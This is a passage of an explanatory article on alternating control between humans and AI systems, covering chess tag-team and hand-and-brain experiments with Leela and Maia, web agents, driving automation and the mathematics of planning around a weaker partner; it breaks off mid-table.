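# Alternating control between a human and an AI on one shared task

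## What alternating control is and what the AI must decide

In alternating control, a human and an AI take turns working on one task, each starting from the state the other left. For example, suppose a strong chess program and a club player share the white pieces and alternate moves without discussing them. The player has just moved a knight from the centre to the edge of the board, where it does little and no longer guards a central pawn. Black has replied by attacking that pawn. The program would not have moved the knight, but it must now choose White's next move, and the club player will make the one after that.

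The move that would be best if both of White's players were strong may be a poor choice here, because only one of them is. The same difficulty arises when a web agent (an AI program that operates a browser for its user) takes over a half-finished form, or when a robot arm takes over in mid-reach from the person steering it.

### Trading control and sharing control

In alternating control, also called traded control, a human and a computer work on the same task at different times. The term "traded control" comes from a report on remotely operated underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report distinguished it from shared control, in which the human and computer work "on the same task at the same time" (quoted in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022).

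Pilots and automation routinely trade control of an airliner. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes pilots who control both the aircraft's course and its altitude during takeoff, may leave altitude to the automation during the climb, often leave both to it while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. Trading control requires answers to questions that sharing it can avoid: when control passes, to whom, and who decides. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, recommend trading control only where the person has enough warning to get back into the task and respond.

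Many systems mix sharing and trading. A driver may feel the car's guiding force on the steering wheel while cruise control handles the speed; de Winter and colleagues count the steering as shared and the speed as traded. Inagaki would call it sharing when the driver steers and the computer handles speed, since they split one job at the same moment. The disagreement disappears if each control is classified separately. Automatic emergency braking can fall into either category. The systems that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA requires on light vehicles brake if the driver has not done so (trading), or add force if the driver is already braking (sharing).

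The chess variant hand and brain is harder to classify. One partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, and the other, the "hand", chooses a move with a piece of that type. They share control over the move as a whole, but each makes half of the decision alone. Advice is neither shared nor traded control. Abbink and colleagues exclude warnings and decision support from shared control, and a person who hears a suggestion and then makes every move never hands over control.

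### Who acts next

A turn rule determines who acts next. The main ones differ in how much each partner can know in advance.

- Strict alternation. In pair Go, two teams of two play the board game Go, and all four players move in a fixed rotation. The official *Rules of Pair Go* forbid partners to exchange information except through their moves. A player who moves out of turn by mistake normally costs the pair three points, and the misplaced stone stays on the board. Google (2017) staged a game in which two Chinese professionals each alternated moves with AlphaGo, the Go program of its subsidiary DeepMind.
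- A coin flip. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, had a strong and a weak chess program play on one side, with a fair coin choosing between them before every move and no consultation.
- The human steps in. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, built a web agent that proposes the next step, while the user may pause it, reject the step or do something else instead.
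- The machine steps in. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, a collision-avoidance system called Auto GCAS warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground, flies the aircraft clear if the pilot does nothing, and then returns control.
- The human chooses every time. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes hand-and-brain chess in which the person picks a role, hand or brain, at the start of each turn.
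- The machine chooses every time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, let a language model decide at each turn of a maze game whether to move itself or give the move to a person.
- A formula chooses. The rule in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future cost of machine control with that of human control and adds the cost of switching. While the human holds control, the machine can take it only by mutual agreement.

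Under strict alternation, the program in the opening case can plan for the club player to move next, but if a coin flip decides who moves, it must prepare for both possibilities. When the human can step in at will, the timing is evidence, unlike the result of a coin flip, because a person who interrupts a working agent presumably had a reason to.

### States, policies and the value of a position

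A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, it is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is. In a team whose members take turns, the state must also include which partner's turn it is. For web agents, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a screenshot and a structured description of the page, which together give the agent a partial view of the state.

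A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers often model an imperfect person's policy as a noisy preference for better actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from a version in which the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha EU(s,a)}$, where $EU$ is the action's expected utility, meaning how good its consequences are on average by the person's own standards. With $\alpha = 0$, the person chooses at random. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For a player with a known goal, $\alpha$ is a crude measure of skill.

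The value of a state is the expected result of continuing from it. If White would win half of all games from some position, draw three in ten and lose the rest, then counting a draw as half a win gives a value of 0.65. Where draws do not matter, the value is the win probability. The value depends on who continues from that state. A position worth 0.65 to a pair of strong players may be worth much less to a strong player paired with a weak one. Most of what follows about choosing moves depends on this difference.

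A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. Leela, the strong engine in the experiments of Hamade and colleagues, has a neural network that estimates the value of a position and suggests moves, and it uses both to guide a search through possible continuations. Maia, the weak engine, was trained on human games to predict the move that a player of a given level would make, and it does not search. The weakest version, Maia 1100, was trained on games between players at roughly the 20th percentile of the online chess site Lichess.

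Hamade and colleagues use a strong chess engine to measure a weak move by its win probability loss, which is how far the move lowers the player's win probability on a scale from 0 to 100. If the engine gave White 60 before the knight moved to the edge and 48 afterwards, the move lost 12 points.

Elo ratings measure players rather than moves. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent is expected to get an average score of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ per game. This is 0.5 for equal ratings, about 0.76 for a 200-point lead, and about 0.91 for a 400-point lead. A player's ordinary rating comes from games played alone, so it does not measure how well a partner copes with the positions that player leaves. Hamade and colleagues note that people who copy an engine's recommended move often cannot follow it up.

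### Adapt, repair and override

Adapting means choosing moves that the partner can follow up well, even if they would be somewhat weaker under ideal play. Suppose the engine's top-rated reply to the attack on the pawn is a counterattack that works only if White's next move is exact. A quieter defence scores a little lower but leaves several good moves to choose from. Because the club player makes the next move, a program that adapts plays the quieter defence.

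Repairing means undoing, correcting or compensating for a partner's weak move while letting the partner keep its turns and its goal. The program could move the knight back to where it came from, which guards the pawn again but uses up a turn. It could also move the knight to a better square, or leave it on the edge and guard the pawn with another piece. Because repairing concerns the partner's last move and adapting concerns its next one, a single move can do both. For example, guarding the pawn with a rook repairs the damage and may also leave the player an easy position.

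Overriding means blocking or replacing the partner's move, or taking the partner's turn. In the example game, the program would have to refuse the knight move, substitute another before Black saw it, or play White's next move itself, and the rules allow none of these. A web agent or a car is often technically able to override its partner, so the question is whether it should.

Whether a move is a repair or an override depends on the partner's goal as well as on whether the partner keeps their turns. Retreating the knight once is a repair if the player simply overlooked the pawn. But if the player keeps sending the knight forward to build an attack and the program keeps bringing it back, the program is overriding the player, who still has every turn but can't accomplish anything with them.

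### Why a partner's move can look weak

The American Go Association's *Pair Go* page warns newcomers that a partner will almost certainly play some stones that perplex them, and that they must work out what those moves mean. An AI has the same problem with the knight, and at least three explanations fit.

The player may lack skill. In that case, White wants to win and both partners see the same board, but the player missed the threat to the pawn. The move was a mistake by the player's own standard, so repairing it helps the player. The AI also has a reason to adapt, because more mistakes are likely.

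Perhaps the player would gladly give up some chance of winning for a sharp attack on the black king. The engine's loss figure then measures the move against a goal the player does not have. Putting the knight back would defeat the purpose of the move, so a helpful program supports the attack or, if the rules allow talking, asks about the player's goal.

Or the player may know from earlier games that this opponent handles such positions badly. In that case the move is better than the engine's estimate, and the program should leave the knight where it is and give its own evaluation less weight.

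The human may also lack information. Evans and colleagues imagine someone who takes an odd route through a small town where the noodle shop has closed. The walker may be heading for the shop without knowing it has closed, or may be making a detour to avoid the temptation of a doughnut store. In the first case, the walker's skill and goal are both fine, and telling them that the shop is closed would help more than any correction.

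Watching for longer does not always show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Reversing both the goal and the way the person pursues it also leaves the behaviour exactly the same, so the club player might be a weak player trying to win or a capable one trying to lose.

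Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that the person wanted to make exactly the moves they made. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

Such assumptions can greatly change what a program infers about a person's preferences. Evans and colleagues assume that people may overvalue pleasures close at hand. They show their program a walker who ends up at the doughnut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that treats every error as random noise infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. From these three observations, their program slightly favors the opposite conclusion, giving a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café and gave in to temptation on the way.

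The assumptions are easy to satisfy in tournament chess because the rules fix the goal and every piece is in view. A weak-looking move therefore usually does reflect weak play. This makes chess a good setting for testing how to work with a less skilled partner, but it makes recognising such a partner too easy to test that skill well. In web tasks, the user's goals are less clear. Participants told Guo and colleagues that they often left preferences unstated, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, until they saw the agent act against them. An agent that saw its user replace the cheapest tube with a more expensive one might wrongly treat the swap as a mistake and reverse it.

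### The AI as the weaker partner

The AI can also be the weaker party. Guo and colleagues found that people took over from web agents when the agents chose the wrong item on a page, repeated a useless action in a loop, or could not handle drop-down menus and captchas. In case studies on five websites, Huq and colleagues reached their highest success rate, 95%, when people and the agent worked together, with people performing only 15.2% of the steps.

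The partner better placed to act can also change from one state to the next, even if neither partner's skill does. In the maze game of Li and colleagues, the language model and the person each control a figure, only one figure moves per turn, and the team succeeds when either figure reaches the target. The model sees the whole map and the person sees only their figure's surroundings, but the person's figure sometimes starts two steps nearer the target. Three of the four models solved nearly every maze alone. Those three gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games where the person started nearer, and almost always kept it when the person did not. They never gave it up without recommending a direction.

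The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone. It passed 60% to 65% of all moves to the person, at much the same rate whether or not the person had the shorter route, while the capable models gave up the move when the person's route was shorter. A count of handoffs is therefore a poor measure of teamwork, because it leaves out when the handoffs happen. Four of the researchers played the human side, so the percentages describe only these games, not people in general.

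## Choosing a move when a weaker partner moves next

A strong program normally picks its moves as if it will also play the ones that follow. Leela, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, so its estimate of a position reflects how Leela would continue. That estimate can be badly wrong when a club player continues instead.

An AI can hurt its team by overestimating its partner, whereas an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps the AI. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an AI chooses a branch and a human then chooses the outcome. In the competitive game, the AI expects the human to hold it to 3 points, but the human errs and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI chooses the branch where a good partner would earn the team 8 points, but the human errs and the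 team gets 1, the worst result available.

Programs that learn by self-play have done very well in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative games, however, they often learn habits that fail with unfamiliar partners, according to *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025).

### The value of a move to the team

An AI can treat its partner's mistakes as part of the environment. If the partner misses a certain kind of reply six times in ten, the AI can include that probability in its planning, as a delivery robot would for a door that sticks one time in ten. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) notes that if the partner's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the AI faces an ordinary one-agent planning problem, a Markov decision process.

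Let $h(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the human plays $a$ in state $s$, and let $p$ be the probability that the human makes the next move. The value of a state to the team is then an average over who moves and what they do:

$$V(s) = (1-p)\,\max_a Q(s,a) \;+\; p \sum_a h(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$, the value of playing $a$ in $s$, is the immediate reward $r$ plus the average value of the states that may follow. $P$ gives the probabilities of those states. In chess, these probabilities include the effect of the opponent's reply. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

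The AI's best response is to play the move with the highest $Q$ on each of its turns. A lone expert does the same with $p = 0$. The two may choose different moves because $Q$ includes $V$, so the human's future mistakes lower the value of moves that lead to difficult states. Under strict alternation, $p$ is 1 after each of the AI's moves and 0 after each of the human's.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) reach the same equation in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, which studies a human, such as a doctor, who receives recommendations from an algorithm. The human follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Mathematically, this is a coin-flip turn rule with $\theta = 1-p$. They prove that the algorithm needs only one fixed choice per state, without randomising or remembering earlier moves. It can find these choices by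 starting with $V = 0$ everywhere, computing the right-hand side of the equation, using the result as the new $V$, and repeating until the values settle.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup. They trained a model to imitate human players, then trained an agent to play with that model as part of its environment. Sixty people each played with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the two trained only with other AI agents in three of the five kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Both cooks act at once in this game, so the experiment tests training with a model of the human partner, but not turn-taking.

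### A sharp move and a quiet move

Suppose the AI must choose between two chess moves. After the sharp move A, the team wins 90% of the time if whoever moves next for the team finds the right reply, and 30% otherwise. After the quiet move B, it wins 75% of the time with the right reply and 65% otherwise. These percentages account for the rest of the game with the same team. The AI always finds the right reply. The human finds it 40% of the time after A and 80% after B.

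If the human moves next, A is worth $0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.54$ and B is worth $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.73$. If the human moves next only with probability $p$, the values are

$$A = (1-p)\,0.90 + p\,0.54 = 0.90 - 0.36p$$

$$B = (1-p)\,0.75 + p\,0.73 = 0.75 - 0.02p$$

The two are equal when $0.15 = 0.34p$, so B is better once $p$ exceeds about 0.44.

| Who moves next | Value of A | Value of B |
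|---|---|---|
| The AI ($p = 0$) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A coin flip decides ($p = 0.5$) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| The human ($p = 1$) | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The right reply is easier to find after B, and missing it loses the team 10 points instead of 60. The smaller loss matters more, because even if the human never found the right reply after B, the team would have 0.65, well above the 0.54 from A. An AI choosing a move before a weaker partner's turn should therefore consider how much a mistake would lose as well as how likely it is.

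An AI that ignores its partner can even leave the team worse off than the human would be alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with two roads that lead to the same place, which gives 1 point per step forever. On their own, the human always takes the plain road. The other road gives an extra 0.1 points on the way, but the human, who never goes there, would take a wrong turn to a place that loses 1 point per step forever. They compare this second road to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

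With $\lambda = 0.5$, the human alone earns 0.5 and the AI alone earns 0.55. If a coin flip decides who chooses at each junction and the AI takes the bonus road whenever it can, the team earns only 0.275 under the paper's formula. The bonus road is worth taking only if the AI makes more than 95% of the choices. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the loss from ignoring the human grows without limit.

The losses in their simulations were smaller. In one machine-maintenance problem, the human always waited instead of repairing the machine when not following a recommendation. An algorithm that assumed full obedience lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return, but it lost nothing when the human followed at least 88% of its recommendations. When the human did repair the machine after it broke down, the largest loss was about 4%. The AI has less reason to change its plan when the human makes only recoverable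 errors.

### The cost of misjudging the partner

The AI seldom knows that the human will find the reply exactly 40% of the time. Let $q$ be the true rate after A. Under strict alternation, A is worth $0.30 + 0.60q$ and B is worth 0.73, so A is better only if $q$ is above about 72%. An error in the AI's estimate of $q$ matters only if the estimate and the true rate are on opposite sides of that threshold.

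If the AI estimates the rate at 80% when it is 40%, it values A at 0.78 and plays it. The team gets 0.54 instead of the 0.73 it would have got from B, a loss of 0.19. If the AI estimates the rate at 40% when it is 80%, it plays B and the team gets 0.73 instead of the 0.78 it would have got from A, a loss of 0.05. The loss from overestimating the partner is almost four times the loss from underestimating them.

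Which mistake is worse depends on the numbers. Suppose the two moves are the same but the possible rates are 70% and 100%. An AI that believes 100% when the truth is 70% plays A and gets 0.72, which is 0.01 less than it would get from B. An AI that believes 70% when the truth is 100% plays B and gets 0.17 less than the 0.90 it would get from A. Underestimating the partner now loses far more than overestimating it. Hamade and colleagues also found underestimating to be the riskier mistake in chess. Programs designed for a weaker partner sometimes did badly with a stronger one, while programs designed for the stronger partner always coped with the weaker one.

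An AI that is unsure how strong its partner is can average over the possibilities. Suppose the human is either a 40% player or an 80% player, and the AI gives the 80% player probability $w$. Then the sharp move, A, is worth $0.54 + 0.24w$. This exceeds 0.73 only if $w$ is above about 0.79, so the AI should play A only if it is at least that sure it has the stronger partner. Current training methods use the same kind of average on a larger scale. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes training an agent to maximize its expected return over a distribution of partner policies.

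A more cautious AI can plan for the worst case. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when an algorithm knows only a range for $\theta$, the plan with the best worst-case result is the one for the lowest value in the range. In a coin-flip team, this means planning for the human to move as often as is plausible. If $p$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the AI would plan for 0.6 and play B. That choice gains about 0.05 if $p$ is 0.6 but gives up about 0.08 if $p$ is 0.2.

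In longer tasks, a small error in the partner model can hurt performance at every step. Carroll and colleagues gave one Overcooked planner the exact model of its simulated partner, and it did well. Another planner, whose model was fitted to a different set of human games, got stuck in loops with the same partner and often scored much worse.

### When the human has the wrong picture of the world

Dimitrakakis and colleagues derive the human's behaviour from a mistaken belief, whereas the discussion so far has taken the human's reply rates as given. In their example, a driver overestimates the risk of an accident and keeps taking over from a self-driving car that is driving well. The driver and the car have the same goal but different models of what their actions will lead to. The researchers call the AI's decision problem in this setting the helper-AI problem.

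Formally, the two share a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor $\gamma$, which works like $\lambda$ above. Each has a model of how likely every next state is, given the current state and both their actions. The AI's model $\mu_1$ is correct, and the human's model $\mu_2$ may be wrong. Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the total reward that $\mu_1$ predicts when the AI follows policy $\pi_1$ and the human follows $\pi_2$, and $u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the total that $\mu_2$ predicts. The AI commits to a policy first. The human sees it and chooses the policy that looks best under the wrong model:

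$$\pi_2^B(\pi_1) = \arg\max_{\pi_2}\, u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The AI therefore looks for the $\pi_1$ that maximises $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^B(\pi_1))$. It uses the true model to judge the result but the false one to predict the human's response. In game theory, a game in which one side commits first is a Stackelberg game.

In this setting, the best policy for an AI that knows the human's model, $\mu_2$, does at least as well as the policy of a naive AI, which assumes that the human's model is correct. Neither can beat a team in which both partners have the correct model.

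The researchers also give a condition under which the knowledge brings a definite gain. Suppose the naive AI has settled on a policy and the human has responded. The AI could now improve its policy if the human kept responding in the same way, but the change might prompt the human to change too. So the AI mixes its old policy with the improved one, using little enough of the improved one that the human still prefers the old response. The guaranteed gain is larger when the AI's change of policy makes a large difference in reality but a small one in the human's model.

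In highway simulations, the human overestimated the danger of the faster lanes and could override the car, with a penalty for each override. When the penalty was small, the naive AI did worse than a human driving alone with the same wrong beliefs. The human kept overriding it, so the team ended up driving the human's way and also incurred the penalties. An AI that knew the human's beliefs did considerably better than either the naive AI or the human alone. The ranking was the same in a second simulation, in which the pair gathered food and maintained a shelter.

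The theory provides little practical guarantee. In *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the naive AI falls short of the ideal team by at most $2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1$ measures the disagreement between the models in the situation where they differ most. With the discount factor in their experiments, 0.95, that is 800 times the disagreement. But the total reward can never exceed $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so the bound is uninformative once the disagreement reaches 0.025, which happens if the human misplaces 1.25 percentage points of probability in a single situation. In the reviews that NIPS published, one referee complained of getting no intuition for how tight such quantities were, and another could not tell whether the bounds were non-trivial.

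Finding the AI's best policy is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The problem is hard because the human looks ahead. Their current action depends on what the AI has committed to do later, so the current state alone is not enough to determine the best move. The researchers instead work backwards from the last step. At each state, they take each possible human action, find the AI's best way of making it look attractive to the human, and keep the best combination. The referees objected that this method is approximate and has no guarantee of coming close to the optimum.

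The more serious limit is that the method assumes the AI has a correct model of the world and of exactly how the human is wrong. In the simulations, the team did better as the penalty for overriding increased, because the human then interfered less. That result would reverse if the AI misjudged the accident risk instead of the human, and the method would not reveal the error.

Later work relaxes the assumption that the AI knows the human's beliefs. An early version of the project, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reported that an AI could help without an accurate model of those beliefs. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) had a simulated AI infer the human's limitations during the task. They found that the human accepts the AI's actions only if their beliefs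 are similar enough, and that bringing those beliefs together can itself have substantial drawbacks. The AI in *More Than Irrational* (2025) updates its estimate of the human's biases after each action and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever it intervenes, so it should intervene only when it expects the improvement to outweigh the penalty.

### Does adapting lock in low standards?

An AI that always plays the quiet move gives its partner no practice in sharp positions, so a weak partner may stay weak. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give this worry some support by proving that if copying the human's current policy is the best plan at one level of human involvement, it is also best at every higher level. In the two-roads example, an AI that flips coins with the human should take the human's road every time, so the human never learns the turning on the other road.

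The AI's own estimate can also stay wrong. If it wrongly believes that the human finds only 40% of the replies after A, it plays B and never sees the replies that would prove it wrong. If it wrongly believes the human finds 80%, it plays A, sees the human fail, and can correct its estimate. In this example, overestimating the partner loses more per game, but underestimating them can lose 0.05 per game indefinitely.

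Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how long the partnership lasts. Suppose that playing A five times would raise the human's rate from 40% to 80%. The team gives up 0.19 in each practice game, or 0.95 in all, and gains 0.05 in each later game by switching to A. It recovers the loss after 19 more games. The AI should play B with a partner it will never meet again. With a regular partner, it should count the human's skill as part of the state, so that the value of a move includes what the human learns from it.

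The objection holds for an AI that plans one game at a time, but the same formula can handle a longer horizon. The AI then needs to estimate how fast its partner learns, which is much harder than estimating a reply rate.

### Partners who react to the AI

People also change their behavior in response to the AI, which a fixed $h(a \mid s)$ leaves out. A club player who notices that the program plays sharp moves only when a strong reply exists may look harder for one. If that raises the player's success rate after A from 40%, the rate with a different partner, to above 72%, A becomes the better move.

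Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt within a single game. Some of their self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move aside. The researchers suspect that this adaptation is why the agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Its model of the human never adapted, so the agent could not learn to take advantage of a partner who did.

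Some reactions fit into the formula easily. If a person's trust falls whenever the AI's move loses a piece, the AI can track trust as part of the state. Reactions to the AI's whole plan are harder to include because they bring back the difficulties of the helper-AI problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that fully modelling how the human's compliance and the AI's recommendations respond to each other at every step would be intractable for complex tasks. They suggest estimating compliance from recent behaviour instead, but warn that this fails wherever the human and the algorithm would choose the same action, because nobody can tell whether the human was following the advice.

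Re-estimating the partner's policy works if the partner changes slowly enough. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that repeats a task with a partner whose policy shifts in an unknown way. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not having used the best policy in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds, if the partner's policy changes by at most about $T^{-\alpha}$ from one round to the next, the paper's algorithm keeps regret to the order of $T^{\max\{1-3\alpha/7,\;1/4\}}$. For $\alpha = 1$, this is $T^{4/7}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be greater than 0. If the partner's changes need not shrink as $T$ grows, no efficient algorithm can give such a guarantee, provided that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in computational learning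 theory, is as hard as researchers believe.

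## Tag-team chess with a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues used chess to test whether a strong player, the "senior," does better by choosing moves that a weaker partner, the "junior," can follow up. By their standard, a good senior leaves positions that a much weaker junior could play well if it took over at any moment. Chess engines can play thousands of games under this condition, and a strong engine can then measure how bad each mistake was.

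### The engines and the games

Leela, the strong engine, is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising continuations and focuses more on moves that have scored well so far. Hamade and colleagues used a small version of Leela, which still plays better than any human.

Maia has a similar network but imitates human players and does not search. CSSLab (2020), a University of Toronto group, trained nine versions of Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each.

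A strong engine with its search cut short would have been a simpler choice of junior partner, but it doesn't make mistakes the way people do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited the engine Stockfish to 15 different search depths and used each version to predict human players' moves. The strongest version predicted even fairly weak players' moves best, which suggests that a shallower search does not make the engine play more like a weak human. Each Maia, by contrast, is most accurate for players rated near those in its training games.

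In the first game, the stochastic tag team, a coin flip before each move decides whether a side's senior or junior plays it. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) replaces the coin with a learned selector that chooses between Maia and Leela. The second game is hand and brain, with the senior as the brain and Maia as the hand. Maia draws its move at random from its predicted probabilities, so the brain cannot predict it exactly.

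The researchers liken the tag team to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over at any time. They compare hand and brain to a program that shortlists stocks for a person to pick from. They also cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a worse move that suits his partner better.

In each match, Leela is the senior on one team and a new agent is the senior on the other. Both juniors are Maia 1100 in the main tests. The new agent must therefore play well enough to survive against Leela, but it can also exploit the other team's Maia.

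### Three ways to build a senior

The simplest agent, TREE, combines Leela's search method with Maia's network. It mostly examines continuations that Maia would be likely to play, and it scores them with Maia's estimates. TREE needs no strong engine, and it works the same way in both games, except that in hand and brain it announces only the type of piece it would move.

EXP looks two moves ahead, to the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either member of a team may make that team's move, which gives four equally likely cases. EXP simulates each case with models of the other three players and asks a strong engine for the win probability at the end. It then plays the move

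$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{s\,\in\,\{00,01,10,11\}} w(m,s)$$

where the two digits of $s$ record who makes each of the next two moves and $w(m,s)$ is the win probability after them. This is a shortened form of the team value formula. It takes the junior's errors into account for two moves and then relies on an estimate that assumes strong play for the rest of the game.

Suppose EXP is choosing between a solid move and a trap that Maia tends to miss. The win probabilities might be as follows.

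| Who replies, and who then moves for EXP's team | Solid move | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, then EXP | 60 | 56 |
| Leela, then Maia | 50 | 48 |
| Maia, then EXP | 66 | 84 |
| Maia, then Maia | 56 | 72 |
| Average | 58 | 65 |

An engine that assumes strong play by both sides scores the solid move at 60 and the trap at 56, so it plays the solid move. EXP sets the trap because it scores the trap at 65 and the solid move at 58.

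In hand and brain, EXP calculates an average win probability for each piece type over the moves Maia might make with it, weighted by how likely Maia is to make each move. It then names the type with the highest average.

ATT is Leela with extra training on games between teams of Leela and Maia, so its evaluation of a position can reflect how a weak partner will affect the rest of the game. Hamade and colleagues consider ATT the most practical of the three because it is the easiest to change and extend. It is the only one that needs training, but EXP has to consult several engines on every move. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) apply the idea of training a strong model alongside a weak one to language models.

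### Stronger in a team, weaker alone

The researchers score each match by win share, the percentage of games a team wins when every draw counts as half a win. The matches ran for between 1,000 and 10,000 games. Two equal teams would each score 50%. The last column gives each agent's score against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

| Senior | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Alone against Leela |
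|---|---|---|---|
| TREE | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| EXP | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| ATT | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela with a partner and lose heavily to it without one. By the Elo formula, EXP's 66.5% score with a partner corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, and its 14% score alone corresponds to a deficit of about 315. The gap is even wider for TREE, which has the best result in hand and brain but scores about one point in 200 games when it plays Leela without a partner.

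The error ranges on the three agents' team scores are at most half a percentage point, so the wins are not luck. The order of EXP and ATT in hand and brain is less certain, because Hamade and colleagues report 55.0% for EXP and 56.0% for ATT in an appendix table, which reverses their order in the main results.

The solo scores rule out the possibility that the new agents are simply better at chess. A senior needs to be strong as well as compatible, so replacing Leela with a senior closer to Maia's strength is not enough to make a good team. The bottom row of the table tests this by making Maia the senior of a team with another Maia. The two match in skill and style, but the team wins only 7.5% in the tag team and 27.5% in hand and brain.

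These matches compare ways of coping with a weaker partner. In all of them, Leela would almost certainly do better if it could make all of its team's moves. The results therefore apply where the weaker partner will take turns anyway, because the rules require it or the task is theirs.

### What a senior gives up and what it gains

To find out where the wins came from, the researchers measured how much win probability each player lost per move. In the matches between EXP's team and Leela's, Leela lost an average of 1.16 points per move and its junior partner, Maia, lost 4.21. Most of the team's errors therefore came from the junior, so a senior could gain more by reducing its partner's mistakes than by perfecting its own moves.

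EXP's own moves were worse than Leela's, losing 1.37 points each, but the Maia on its team lost only 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the Maia on Leela's team. The two Maias are identical, so the difference must come from the positions they faced. The next table shows the same comparison for all three agents.

| Points of win probability per move | TREE | EXP | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more the senior loses than Leela | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
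| How much less its junior loses than Leela's junior | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Net gain | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

TREE has the largest effect on the juniors, but its own weaker play offsets most of that benefit. EXP has nearly as large an effect and loses less than a third as much through weaker play, which fits its much higher score in the tag team.

The losses overstate how much the seniors give up. A strong engine evaluates each move as if strong players would finish the game, so in the earlier example it would count EXP's trap as a four-point loss, even though the trap raises the team's chances.

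The advantage of the new agents' junior over Leela's junior also grows as the position improves. A single blunder can lose the game from a winning position, but in a losing position even a good move can't raise the win probability by much. A senior that adapts can therefore gain the most when its team is ahead, since the junior's errors do the most damage then.

### Tricking the other side's junior

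A gap between the two juniors can arise either because the new agent leaves its own Maia easier positions or because it leaves the opposing Maia harder ones. Only the first helps its partner, so Hamade and colleagues looked for three separate effects.

Tricking is the extra loss that a senior's move causes if the opposing junior replies. Helping is how much the move reduces the loss of the senior's own junior on the team's next move, after the opponents have replied. Any effect that appears after those two moves is indirect, such as an opening choice that leads to a simpler game much later. The researchers corrected for the different positions the two teams faced, which would have made a direct comparison misleading. The figures in brackets are for Leela in the same games.

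| Points of win probability | TREE | EXP | ATT |
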